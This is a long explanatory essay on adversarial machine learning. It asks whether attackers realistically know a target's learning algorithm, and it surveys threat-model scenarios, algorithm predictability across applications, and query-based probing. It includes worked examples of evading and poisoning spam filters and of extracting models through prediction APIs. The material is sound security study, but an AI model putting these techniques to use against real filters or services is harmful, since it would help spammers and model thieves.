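# Is it realistic to assume that an attacker knows the learning algorithm?

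## What an attacker can know about a learning system

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field's first work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to a spam email could get it past a simple filter while keeping it readable. A study in this field usually begins with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Researchers tend to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, the procedure that turns training data into a trained model. Whether that assumption is realistic depends first on what it means to know an algorithm, which a spam filter can illustrate.

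Suppose a spammer wants to reach the customers of a large mail provider. He cannot inspect the provider's filter, because its code and the mail it learned from are on the provider's machines. He can open an account, send himself messages and see whether they reach the inbox or the spam folder. He also knows that the filter works on text and learned from examples of spam and ordinary mail, but he would like to know which learning method the provider chose.

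Such a filter does not work on the message directly. Software first turns each message into a list of numbers, its feature representation; the simplest kind counts how often each word occurs. The learning algorithm then goes through thousands of messages that people have labelled as spam or not, and sets the model's parameters. In a linear model these are one weight *w* for each word and a constant *b*, and the trained filter computes

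score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

where *x*₁ is the count of the first word, and so on. A positive score means spam. Different algorithms arrive at the weights differently. Naive Bayes, an old and simple one, compares how often each word turns up in spam and in ordinary mail. A support vector machine looks for the weights that separate the two piles by the widest margin. From the same mail they would generally produce different numbers.

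Suppose training has given "cheap" a weight of 2, "watch" a weight of 1 and "meeting" a weight of −2, with *b* at −1.5 and every other word at zero. An advertisement for a cheap watch scores 2 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5 and goes to the spam folder. If the spammer writes "che4p" instead, the filter has no weight for the new word, so the score drops to −0.5 and the message reaches the inbox. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) uses this misspelling as an example. Keeping "cheap" and adding "meeting" once has the same effect on the score. Both are evasion attacks, which change an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, without changing the model. The provider will eventually retrain on the new spam, and "che4p" will then get its own weight. Against an image classifier, the attacker changes pixels instead of words, looking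 for a perturbation δ that is too small for a person to notice but makes the classifier give the image *x* + δ a wrong label.

A poisoning attack changes the training data instead. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, imagine a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Beforehand he sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two are identical to a filter that registers only which words a message contains, and not their order or number, so such a filter, once it has trained on the harmless one as ordinary mail, will be inclined to let the pitch through. The trick fails if the provider does not retrain before the campaign starts. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, write the general problem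 as one optimisation inside another:

choose the planted data *P* to maximise *L*(*V*, *ŵ*), where *ŵ* minimises 𝓛(*D* ∪ *P*, *w*)

Here *L* measures the model's errors on clean test data *V*, and 𝓛 is the quantity that the learner minimises when it trains on its ordinary data *D* together with the planted data. The second half of the line represents the learning algorithm. A poisoner needs this algorithm, or a stand-in for it, to calculate what the target will learn from the messages he plants. An evader who had obtained the finished weights would not need it.

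### Four components and four scenarios

Biggio and Roli divide what an attacker can know into four components: the training data *D*, the feature representation *X*, the learning algorithm *f* (together with the objective it minimises) and the parameters *w*. They write these as θ = (*D*, *X*, *f*, *w*) and put a hat on any component that the attacker has to estimate or replace. The 2014 version by Biggio and colleagues has a fifth component, feedback from the deployed classifier, which the spammer gets from his test account. The main scenarios in the literature differ in which components the attacker has to estimate or replace.

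| Scenario | Notation | The spammer's position |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | (*D*, *X*, *f*, *w*) | He has the provider's mail archive, the code and every weight. |
| Limited knowledge (grey-box) with surrogate data | (*D̂*, *X*, *f*, *ŵ*) | He knows that the filter applies Naive Bayes to word counts, and trains a copy on mail he has collected himself. |
| Limited knowledge (grey-box) with a surrogate learner | (*D̂*, *X*, *f̂*, *ŵ*) | He knows about the word counts but not about Naive Bayes, and trains some other learner. |
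| Black-box | (*D̂*, *X̂*, *f̂*, *ŵ*) | He has guesses about all four, and perhaps the verdicts on his test messages. |

An attacker who doesn't have the target model's parameters can train a substitute, called a surrogate model, develop the attack on it, and then use that attack on the target. Transferability is the degree to which an attack built on one model also works on another. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) review 164 attacks on image classifiers in *SoK*. They say that success depends on how closely the surrogate's decision boundaries resemble the target's, at least where it matters for the attack, and on whether the attack exploits something general or a quirk of the surrogate.

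In this scheme, the value of knowing the algorithm is how much better an attacker with *f* does than an otherwise equal attacker with *f̂*. Published results do not always isolate this difference. Muñoz-González and colleagues give the attacker with a surrogate learner the real training data, so comparing their two limited-knowledge scenarios changes the attacker's knowledge of both the data and the algorithm. They and Biggio and Roli also use "surrogate learner" for an attacker who knows the algorithm but finds it too hard to optimise against, so *f̂* does not always mean that the attacker doesn't know the algorithm.

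Biggio and Roli also doubt that any attacker has zero knowledge. Some malware detectors run a program and record its behavior. Adding code that never executes will not change such a detector's verdict, so an attacker must at least know what kind of features it uses. For images, the features are the pixels. If a network tells animals apart, its builders obviously trained it on pictures of those animals. An attacker can therefore infer a fair amount about *X* and *D* from the task, but it is much less clear how much they can infer about *f*.

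The label "black-box" doesn't reliably indicate whether an attacker knows the learning algorithm. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a black-box attacker as someone who may be able to query the model but has no other information about how it was trained. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) studies attacks that reveal whether a given record was in the training data. Its attacker also has "black-box query access", but in one version knows the model's type, its architecture and the training algorithm. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) uses "black-box transfer attack" for an attack that relies on partial knowledge and a surrogate model, which Biggio and Roli would call grey-box. A successful black-box attack is therefore evidence about whether attackers need to know the algorithm only once one has checked what that attacker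 was assumed to know.

### Levels of knowing the algorithm

The component *f* is itself a bundle. Biggio and Roli's own examples of knowing "the kind of learning algorithm" run from knowing that a classifier is linear to knowing the exact architecture of a neural network, and they put hyperparameters, the settings that a builder chooses before training, in with *w*. Cinà and colleagues list hyperparameters, initialisation and the training algorithm as separate items. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, whose experiments vary the attacker's knowledge one dimension at a time, ask whether the attacker knows the class of algorithm and, separately, whether the training algorithm and the parameters are secret. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), a survey, treats the randomness used in training as something distinct from the parameters. Between them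 these authors distinguish four levels:

1. the algorithm family, such as linear model, decision-tree ensemble or deep network;
2. the architecture of a neural network (its layers, their sizes and their connections) or, for other learners, the variant;
3. the hyperparameters;
4. the training procedure, including its random draws.

An attacker who knows only the family of a spam filter's learning algorithm already knows a lot. In a linear model, each occurrence of a word changes the score by a fixed amount, regardless of the words around it, so enough innocent words will outweigh any sales pitch. This may not work against a decision-tree ensemble, which passes the message through many branching series of questions, because an innocent word might count only in messages that contain no web link. Knowing the variant helps the attacker choose how often to repeat a word. One version of Naive Bayes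 counts every occurrence of a word, while another registers only whether the word is present. Adding "meeting" twenty times helps against the first version, but nineteen of those copies have no effect on the second.

The main hyperparameter of Naive Bayes, its smoothing constant, controls how far a rare word can move the score, and therefore how many planted messages a poisoner needs. The poisoner would also want to know the training procedure, including when the provider retrains and on whose mail. Randomness matters little because Naive Bayes works by counting, so the same mail always gives the same weights.

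When the target is an image classifier, knowing the family leaves far more unknown. An attacker who knows that it is a deep network can attack a surrogate by following gradients, that is, by computing which small changes to the pixels alter the output fastest, but he knows almost nothing about the network's structure. Suciu and colleagues, for example, describe a small network of their own that sorts pictures into ten classes. Its architecture consists of four convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters (32, 64, 128 and 128 of them), then a layer of 1,024 units, then the ten outputs, with some pooling and dropout layers in between. The hyperparameters include a learning rate of 0.0009, batches of 32 images and 25 passes through the data. The training procedure is Adam, a common form of gradient training.

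An attacker who knew the architecture could build a surrogate with the same layers. If he also knew the hyperparameters, he could train it in the same way, and a poisoner could work out from the batch size that four planted images make up an eighth of a batch. He would still not get the target's weights, even if he had the target's data. Such networks normally start with random weights and take their training images in random order, so training twice with the same settings and data produces different weights.

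Someone who knows only the application could quite possibly guess the family of algorithm. If a system recognises photographs, for example, one can infer that it uses a deep network and some form of gradient training. An outsider could guess the architecture only where builders choose from a handful of published designs. This does happen, and Suciu and colleagues give the example of a commercial malware detector that may combine a publicly known architecture with private data. The hyperparameters might be guessable if the builder kept a software library's default settings, but an outsider has no particular reason to count on that. The random draws cannot be inferred from the application. The argument that algorithm choices are predictable therefore supports an attack that needs only the family, and assuming that the attacker knows the layers and the learning rate requires a further argument.

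### Two different claims

People who say that an attacker knows the algorithm may mean that real attackers do know it. Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) make this descriptive claim outright in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*. Their attack extracts facts about a model's training data, and it requires the attacker to know the algorithm. They call this reasonable because vendors do not treat the choice of algorithm as sensitive and sometimes advertise it. Their example is the speech recogniser NaturallySpeaking, whose maker disclosed on its website and in patents that version 12 used hidden Markov models, a standard statistical method for sequences. The example is good, but it covers only one product, and they do not estimate how many vendors are as open.

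*Adversarial Learning* (2017), a critical review, comes closest to rejecting the assumption that an attacker knows the algorithm. It calls full knowledge of a classifier unrealistic unless the classifier is public or the attacker is an insider. But full knowledge there includes the learned parameters, so the objection is consistent with most attackers knowing the algorithm.

Others make the normative claim that whoever evaluates a system's security should assume the attacker has this knowledge. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) bases this claim on an analogy with cryptography, where Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Barreno and colleagues make both the factual and the normative claim within a few lines. They assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm, think this "the most accurate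 assumption for most cases", and add that if they are wrong, they would rather overestimate the attacker than underestimate him. Because this preference is not a prediction about attackers, it would stand even if hardly any spammers knew the algorithm.

It can therefore be right to assume that an attacker knows the learning algorithm even where real attackers don't. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, makes a similar argument about perfect knowledge. An attacker is not very likely to obtain the trained parameters, but testing as if he had them gives an upper bound on the damage. The same reasoning applies to the algorithm.

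Conversely, suppose every spammer knows which algorithm the provider uses, but none acts on it because crude tricks take less effort than training a surrogate. This is plausible, since Biggio and Roli describe spammers who padded their messages with innocent words guessed at random from a vocabulary. A provider that wants to forecast how much spam will get through next month should then simulate the crude tricks, because simulating an expert with a surrogate would make the forecast too high. Suciu and colleagues object to overestimating attackers for a similar reason, that it gives an inaccurate picture of the threat to real systems. But if the provider were choosing a filter to keep for years, it would have good reason to test against the expert as well, since spammers could change their methods in that time.

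## Guessing the algorithm from the application

The argument that algorithm choices are predictable assumes that an attacker can see what task a system performs and that, for many tasks, most builders choose one of a few algorithms. If both assumptions hold, the attacker has a good chance of guessing the learning algorithm without breaking into anything.

The premise about the task is the safer one. Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker knows what a classifier is for because every other user does too. But the task he sees can be broader than the one the model performs. When a bank declines a card payment, the refusal may come from a fraud model, a spending limit or a fixed rule about foreign merchants, and the customer cannot tell which. Other systems have no outside users, and an outsider may not know that they exist. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical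 Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who build AI systems in industry, and 25.1% of them gave third parties no access to the data, the model, its inputs or its outputs.

The other premise concerns thousands of builders, most of whom have never met. Supporting it requires a reason why they would choose similar algorithms and some evidence that they do.

### Why builders make the same choices

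The best-documented reason is that builders reuse existing models. Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of data and computing power, so builders often download a model that someone else has pretrained on broad data, then fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% said they used none.

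These builders also tend to download the same models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed five years of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. They found that 2,875 of the 851,000 models in their data, about a third of one percent, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted over 3 billion downloads of some 1,500 open language models between November 2023 and March 2026. This total does not show how concentrated the downloads were, but it shows that large-scale reuse continued into 2026.

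Model reuse helps attackers. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced which models on Hugging Face descend from which. IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Some were fine-tuned, and others were quantised, meaning their weights were stored with fewer digits to save memory. Neither operation normally changes the layers, so someone who correctly guesses that a product descends from Granite 3.1 knows its architecture and can download weights that are probably close to the product's own.

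The cost of running a model narrows the choice further. Longpre and colleagues found that the mean size of downloaded models grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but a few very large models account for most of that increase. The median grew only from 326 million to 406 million. Most downloads are still of models that run on modest hardware, which rules out many of the newest designs.

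Some organisations buy their AI systems instead of choosing an algorithm themselves. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that a third of all AI use cases were third-party systems. Customers of one vendor may well share one learning algorithm. An attacker may not even have to identify it. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* describes one attacker who knows nothing about the target model's structure but can use the commercial service that trained it. He uploads his own data and gets back a model trained with the same hidden algorithm.

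The evidence for the remaining causes is less direct. One is shared software. Grosse and colleagues found that 88.8% of the practitioners they surveyed built on open-source code, and Laufer and colleagues found that Transformers was the most common library on Hugging Face. But a library usually contains many algorithms, so two builders using the same library can still choose different ones. Public accuracy rankings and published reference systems probably matter too, since a builder starting a new project has good reason to try whatever ranks near the top, and a programmer can copy a reference system along with its code. It is hard to say how many builders follow a ranking or copy a reference system, but the history of spam filtering suggests that the effect can be large.

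### Measuring predictability

Two numbers describe how predictable a choice is. One is the share of the commonest algorithm, which is also the chance that an attacker who names that algorithm is right the first time. The other is entropy, which takes account of how the remaining choices are spread:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ log₂ *p*ₙ)

Here *p*₁ is the share of systems that use the first algorithm, and so on. The result is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss and zero means that every builder uses the same algorithm.

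Take an invented task for which 70% of systems use boosted trees, 20% a neural network and 10% a linear model. The attacker's first guess has a 70% chance of being right, and his first two guesses together have a 90% chance. The entropy is

0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 1.16 bits

whereas three equally common algorithms would give 1.58 bits. Now keep the 70% but divide the other 30% evenly among thirty rare methods. The first guess is exactly as good as before, but the entropy doubles to about 2.35 bits, and an attacker whose first guess fails has little idea what to try next.

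The answer also depends on how specific the guess has to be. If each of the three families in the example came in ten equally common architectures, the chance of naming the right architecture first would be 7%, and the entropy would rise by log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, to 4.48 bits. An attacker could then usually guess the family but rarely the architecture. Shares this clear-cut are rarely available for real applications, so the estimates for them have to be rougher.

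### Documents and spam

In the 2000s, the obvious guess for a spam filter's learning algorithm was Naive Bayes. Researchers had used it to classify documents since the 1960s, and a group from Stanford and Microsoft applied it to junk mail in 1998. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham published an essay, *A Plan for Spam*, describing a method so simple that other programmers soon built free filters with it.

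In its usual form for word counts, the method gives each word the weight

*w*ᵢ = log₂ ( P(word *i* | spam) / P(word *i* | ordinary mail) )

These weights go into the earlier linear score, where the constant *b* now reflects how common spam is overall. A word that is four times as frequent in spam as in ordinary mail gets a weight of 2, as "cheap" did in the earlier example. The method is naive because it adds the weights as if words occurred independently, although "cheap" and "watch" tend to appear in the same advertisements. This simplification makes training so quick that a home computer could retrain a filter on its owner's mail.

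An attacker who guessed that SpamBayes, one of the free filters, used Naive Bayes would have been right about the general approach and the features, but wrong about the variant. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), SpamBayes scores each word, or token, by its occurrence in spam and in ordinary mail, and treats the tokens as independent, as Naive Bayes does. But it then combines the scores by Fisher's method, a statistical procedure for pooling the results of several tests, and it can label a message "unsure" as well as spam or not spam.

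Naive Bayes was also never the only candidate. By the end of the 1990s researchers had found that support vector machines often classified documents more accurately, and Huang and colleagues name both as examples of the learners in spam filters, intrusion detectors and virus detectors. For text, both usually amount to a linear model over words, so "a linear model over word counts" was a safer guess than "Naive Bayes" and remained accurate for longer.

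Today someone building a document classifier would more likely fine-tune a transformer, a network that computes how each word in a text bears on the others. The usual kind for classification is an encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers for a classifier to work on. The standard example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Longpre and colleagues report that text encoders fell from 76.8% of Hugging Face downloads before late 2022 to 32.8% in 2025. The mix of tasks also changed over that period. Models that classify text or turn it into numbers fell from about three quarters of downloads to 22.9%, while models for images and audio took a much larger share. An encoder may therefore be as good a guess as before for an attacker who already knows that the target classifies documents.

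The attacker gets more from a correct guess than the spammer of 2002 did. The popular encoders come in a few standard sizes, so he has a short list of architectures and their tokenizers. A large mail provider is harder to predict because, if it trains its own filter from scratch, its choice won't show up in download counts.

### Images

For image recognition, "deep network" has been the right guess since about 2012, when a convolutional network won the field's main contest, ImageNet, by a wide margin. "Convolutional network" was a good, more specific guess for most of the following decade. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on classifiers, still described such networks as the common choice in computer vision. The same year, researchers at Google introduced the vision transformer,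 which cuts a picture into square patches and treats them much as a text transformer treats words.

Vision transformers have only partly replaced convolutional networks. In the all-time ranking by Longpre and colleagues, the third most downloaded model is a version of YOLO, an object detector built largely from convolutional layers, with 2.4% of downloads. One of OpenAI's CLIP encoders, a vision transformer trained to match pictures with captions, is fourth with 2.1%. Many developers train only a small classifier on top of a general-purpose encoder like this one.

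In RARE25, a medical contest from 2025, eleven teams built systems to spot early cancerous changes in the oesophagus. The winners combined a ResNet-50, a convolutional design from 2015, with a large vision transformer called DINOv3, which they adapted by training a small set of additional weights. The team listed second trained a different transformer, MaxViT-Tiny, on the contest's own images. An attacker would have guessed that both systems were deep networks, but no single guess at the architecture would have been right for both.

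When builders do share an encoder, however, a correct guess can give an attacker the model's parameters as well as its architecture. Laufer and colleagues found that the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a detector of explicit images, which its public documentation describes as a fine-tuned vision transformer. They suggest that people may use it for content moderation. If a website runs this model unchanged, an attacker who guesses that it does can download the exact parameters and so have perfect knowledge of the model. Such a specific guess soon goes out of date, though. Meta has released three generations of its DINO encoders since 2021, roughly one every two years.

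### Malware, fraud and other tables

The argument is much weaker for malware. Suciu and colleagues ran their poisoning attack against four systems: their image recogniser, an Android malware detector, a program that predicts from Twitter posts which software flaws criminals will exploit, and a predictor of data breaches. Where a system was not public, they rebuilt it with its original algorithm. The image recogniser was a convolutional network, and the other three used linear support vector machines or random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. An attacker who always guessed "deep network" would have been right about one system in four. But the attacker could not safely rule out deep networks for malware either, since Rosenberg and colleagues cite an attack on a deep network that detected malware by inspecting files without running them.

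Part of the reason is that program files are harder to standardize than pictures. Software can shrink or pad a picture to a standard size, and one kind of network suits nearly all pictures. A program file can be anything from a few kilobytes to several gigabytes, and cutting it short may remove the malicious part. Rosenberg and colleagues add that security classifiers usually mix several types of features. A phishing detector, for example, might combine the text of a web address with facts about the server behind it. The builder has to decide what to measure before choosing an algorithm, and different measurements suit different algorithms. An attacker who knows only the application can therefore narrow the algorithm down to a short list of families at best.

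Knowing that a model detects fraud narrows down the likely algorithms but doesn't identify the exact one. A bank typically stores payments in a table with one row per payment and columns for the amount, time and merchant. For decades, developers have handled such tables mainly with linear models, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Boosting adds small decision trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. An attacker could reasonably guess that a fraud model uses boosted trees, and could get a short list of variants from a few popular libraries.

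This guess has stayed reliable longer than most, but it is becoming less so. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data with a public leaderboard, found that boosted trees were still competitive. But deep networks had caught up when they had more time to train and could combine several models, and pretrained "foundation models" for tables excelled on smaller datasets. The benchmark also showed that careful tuning contributes a lot to a method's accuracy. A bank that cares about accuracy is therefore unlikely to keep a library's default hyperparameters, so an attacker who guesses the right family of algorithms should not expect to know the settings.

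### Text generation

The algorithm family is easiest to guess for text generation. Nearly every system that writes fluent text uses a decoder-only transformer, which predicts the next token from the tokens before it. An attacker can also fairly safely assume that training began with next-token prediction on a very large collection of text. Both guesses would have been right for OpenAI's first GPT models in 2018 and 2019.

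The odds fall quickly below that level. A growing minority of models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the parameters for each token. Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion at a time. Such models made up 1.6% of the total in Longpre and colleagues' download data in 2025, about seven times their earlier share. Guessing the exact model is harder still. Among models released in the year to August 2025, the most popular, DeepSeek-R1, had 2.8% of downloads. That figure covers every kind of model, so the odds are better for someone who knows that the target generates text, but they are still far lower than the odds of guessing the family. The answer also changes quickly. Longpre and colleagues count downloads only in the first year after a model's creation, partly because a better or more efficient version has typically appeared by then.

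In speech recognition, a good guess about the algorithm can go out of date. In 2013, Ateniese and colleagues cited a leading commercial recogniser that used hidden Markov models. An attacker who relied on that example now would probably be wrong, since the popular open speech models, such as OpenAI's Whisper, are transformers.

### Systems that do not fit the guess

Many systems use several learning algorithms, not just one. Chris Deotte, who competes on the data-science site Kaggle, won a contest to predict how long people would listen to a podcast, and he describes his method on the blog of the chip maker Nvidia. He trained many models, including boosted trees, neural networks, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour methods, then trained further models to combine their predictions. Nvidia has an interest in promoting a method that needs so much computing, but *TabArena* independently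 found that combining different kinds of model gave the best results on tabular data. An attacker who guessed "boosted trees" for Deotte's system would have been right about one part of it, but would not have known the other parts or how much weight each one had.

Security systems also combine learned models with fixed rules. Biggio and Roli recount how spammers began in 2005 to put their text inside images, where word-based filters could not read it. Defenders responded with digital fingerprints of known spam images and software that extracts text from images, and later with classifiers trained on visual features. If a mail provider had added all of these to its text classifier, a spammer who correctly guessed that the text classifier used Naive Bayes would still not have known about the fingerprints or the image classifier.

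In-house designs are another exception, although it is hard to say how common they are. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 90.5% of respondents wrote at least some of their own code and 37.8% relied on an expert in the application, but neither figure shows that their algorithms were unusual. A programmer can write an ordinary random forest from scratch, and a fraud expert is more likely to invent a new feature than a new learning algorithm. Expert involvement is therefore better evidence that the features are hard to predict than that the algorithm is.

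Some tasks, such as detecting attacks on computer networks, have no usual algorithm for an attacker to guess. Huang and colleagues study a detector that learns the main patterns of normal traffic and raises an alarm when traffic departs from them. It uses principal component analysis, a method for summarising many measurements in a few dimensions. Huang and colleagues also discuss Polygraph, which learns to recognise viruses that change their form, using one learner that looks for features occurring together and another that resembles Naive Bayes. Ateniese and colleagues attacked a classifier of network traffic that used support vector machines. These systems do related jobs, but knowing the algorithm in one would not help much in guessing the algorithm in another. Huang and colleagues assume the attacker knows that the network operator uses the detector based on principal component analysis,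 but he could hardly have worked that out from the application and would need some other source.

### Published systems and deployed ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from published systems. If the deployed systems an attacker faces use algorithms in different proportions, he will misjudge how common each algorithm is.

Longpre and colleagues call download counts a proxy for use at best. They give the example of a widely used program that automatically downloads a small language model, OPT-125M, whenever its developers test their code, although hardly anyone uses the model. They correct for some of this by counting one download per user per day and ignoring older models. A more basic problem is that the counts cover only models that people share. No firm needs to download a Naive Bayes filter or a set of boosted trees, because it can train one on its own data in minutes, so Hugging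 Face data will exaggerate the place of deep networks. The counts also leave out models that a developer offers only as an online service. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that such closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue.

Surveys of practitioners suggest that simpler models are more common than the download rankings imply. In the Bank of England survey, 75% of firms used AI, but foundation models made up only 17% of use cases. More than half of the respondents in the survey by Grosse and colleagues worked with inputs of between 10 and 1,000 features, whereas a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000. Many of these systems evidently work on tables or short lists of measurements, where a linear model or a set of trees is a natural choice. However, the Bank of England survey covers only British finance in 2024, and the other survey leans towards Europe and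 North America and relies on what people said about their own systems in 2023.

Contest results are also misleading in a different way, because contests reward accuracy almost regardless of how much time and computation a model needs. A competitor can combine hundreds of models to gain a fraction of a percent in accuracy. A bank checking a payment has to respond while the customer waits at the till, and 35.8% of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues needed results in real time. Very large ensembles are therefore probably rarer in deployment than on leaderboards, so guessing a single common algorithm is somewhat safer than the contest results suggest.

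Deployed systems are also older than the newest methods. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a large model may be deployed more than a year after it is developed, and a system that works can stay in place much longer. If an attacker can find out when a bank last rebuilt its fraud detection system, the method that led the rankings at that time is therefore a better guess than the current leader.

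## Testing the guess by querying the system

An attacker who has guessed the learning algorithm from the application may be able to check the guess by querying the system. Many systems return an output to anyone who sends an input, and the output depends partly on how the model was built. What the attacker can learn depends on what he already knows, how many inputs he can send and how detailed the outputs are.

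Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied a version of this problem in *Adversarial Learning*, a 2005 conference paper that shares its title with the later critical review. They considered it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows a classifier perfectly, and asked instead how many queries he needs to learn enough to get past it.

### What a spammer can learn from verdicts

In Lowd and Meek's problem, the attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers. He can send any other message and see the verdict. He also has an ideal message *x*\*, the one that would sell best, and a cost for departing from it:

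*a*(*x*) = *a*₁|*x*₁ − *x*₁\*| + … + *a*ₙ|*x*ₙ − *x*ₙ\*|

where *a*ᵢ is the price of changing feature *i* by one unit. He wants the cheapest message that the filter delivers, and he doesn't need to recover the filter's weights if he can find that message without them. Lowd and Meek call a set of classifiers learnable if one procedure finds such a message for every classifier in the set, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the classifier's description. The difference is enormous in practice. With 1,000 features, *n*² queries would be a million, whereas 2ⁿ is a number with 302 digits.

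Linear classifiers are easy targets. If the features are continuous, the attacker can get as close as he likes to the smallest change that evades detection. If each feature is only the presence or absence of a word, and every change counts equally, he can always find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The small filter described earlier shows why. It blocks "cheap watch" but delivers "cheap watch meeting lunch Tuesday". The spammer removes the added words one at a time and finds that only "meeting" makes a difference, so its weight must be negative. In a linear filter, a word has the same weight in every message, so he can use "meeting" in his next advertisement too.

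That last step depends on knowing that the filter is linear. *Classifier Evasion*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, explicitly assumes that the attacker knows the family of classifiers but not which member he faces. Some such restriction is necessary. Lowd and Meek give the example of a classifier that lets through two inputs and blocks everything else. If the attacker starts with the one that suits him less, he can find the other only by luck or by an exponentially long search.

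The family can still be fairly broad. The same procedure works against Naive Bayes, linear support vector machines, logistic regression (also called maximum entropy models) and other linear classifiers. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the result to any classifier whose blocked inputs, or whose accepted inputs, form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. For example, it covers an anomaly detector that accepts everything within a fixed distance of an average. For this kind of evasion, the attacker has to know roughly what shape the decision rule has, but not which algorithm produced it.

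Lowd and Meek tested their method on two filters, a Naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. The simulated spammer knew only a list of English words, not all of the roughly 290,000 features. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000, for the maximum entropy filter and a list of 1,000 random words, to 261,000, for Naive Bayes and a dictionary of 23,000 words. Over half the time, the cost of the message he found was at most 17% above the lowest possible. But these figures exclude the runs in which he never found a single word that changed the filter's classification. This happened in 16.3% of the runs against Naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against the maximum entropy filter.

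### Copying the model to check the guess

Lowd and Meek's spammer relies on his guess about the family without testing it. He can test it by using some of the system's answers to build a copy of the model from that family, then checking whether the copy predicts other answers. Copying a model through its answers is called model extraction. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that it can take few queries when a system returns a confidence value with each verdict.

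Logistic regression is the simplest case. It turns the linear score into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so anyone who sees *p* can calculate the score as ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Each answer then gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant, so an attacker needs *n* + 1 suitably chosen queries to solve for *n* weights and the constant.

Suppose the small spam filter reports such probabilities. An empty message gets 0.18, "cheap" gets 0.62 and "watch" gets 0.38. These correspond to scores of about −1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the constant is −1.5 and the two weights are 2 and 1. If the filter is linear, "cheap watch" must score 1.5 and get a probability of 0.82. A decision tree could give almost any other probability. One correct prediction is weak evidence for a linear model, but a few hundred would be strong evidence.

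Tramèr and colleagues call the general strategy "extract-and-test". The attacker tries several assumptions and keeps the one whose copy agrees best with the target on a set of test inputs. He can reuse the target's answers for each assumption, so he doesn't have to query the target again.

They attacked models that they had trained themselves on two commercial services. At Amazon, they copied a classifier of handwritten digits with 650 queries and a model that predicted people's income with 1,485 queries, which cost 15 cents. At BigML, they copied two decision trees with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies agreed with the originals on every tested input. However, they already knew the model class from the services or their documentation, so these results mostly show how easy copying is after a correct guess. They used extract-and-test for details that the documentation left out. For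 example, it indicated that Amazon's models for several classes used softmax regression, which fits all the classes jointly, while BigML trained a separate classifier for each class and rescaled the results.

A poor fit in this kind of test doesn't always refute the guess, because training a copy of a neural network can get stuck at a mediocre solution even when the architecture is right. A good fit identifies the form of the model more reliably than the algorithm that trained it. Naive Bayes and logistic regression both give probabilities of the form in the example, so recovering the three weights correctly doesn't show which algorithm produced them, which is a problem for a poisoner but not for an evader.

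### Predicting the architecture and the training choices

Neural networks have too many possible designs for an attacker to train a copy of the target with each one. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh et al. (2017) instead trained a classifier, which they called a "metamodel", to recognise the design. They began with 10,000 small networks that read handwritten digits and differed in twelve attributes, including the number of layers, the optimiser, the batch size and the share of the data used for training. After discarding the inaccurate networks and adding ensembles of the rest, they had 11,282 models. They sent the same 100 images to each of 5,000 of these models, trained the metamodel to predict the attributes from the answers, and tested it on 1,000 models not used in its training.

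The metamodel predicted 73.4% of the attributes correctly on average, compared with 34.9% for random guessing. It did best on structural features that leave a clear trace in the outputs, such as max-pooling (a step that shrinks the image between layers), which it predicted with 94.9% accuracy. More surprisingly, it identified which of three optimisers had been used in 71.8% of cases. Batch size was harder to predict, with 50.4% accuracy. When Oh and colleagues also optimised the images to be as revealing as possible, the average rose to 80.1%.

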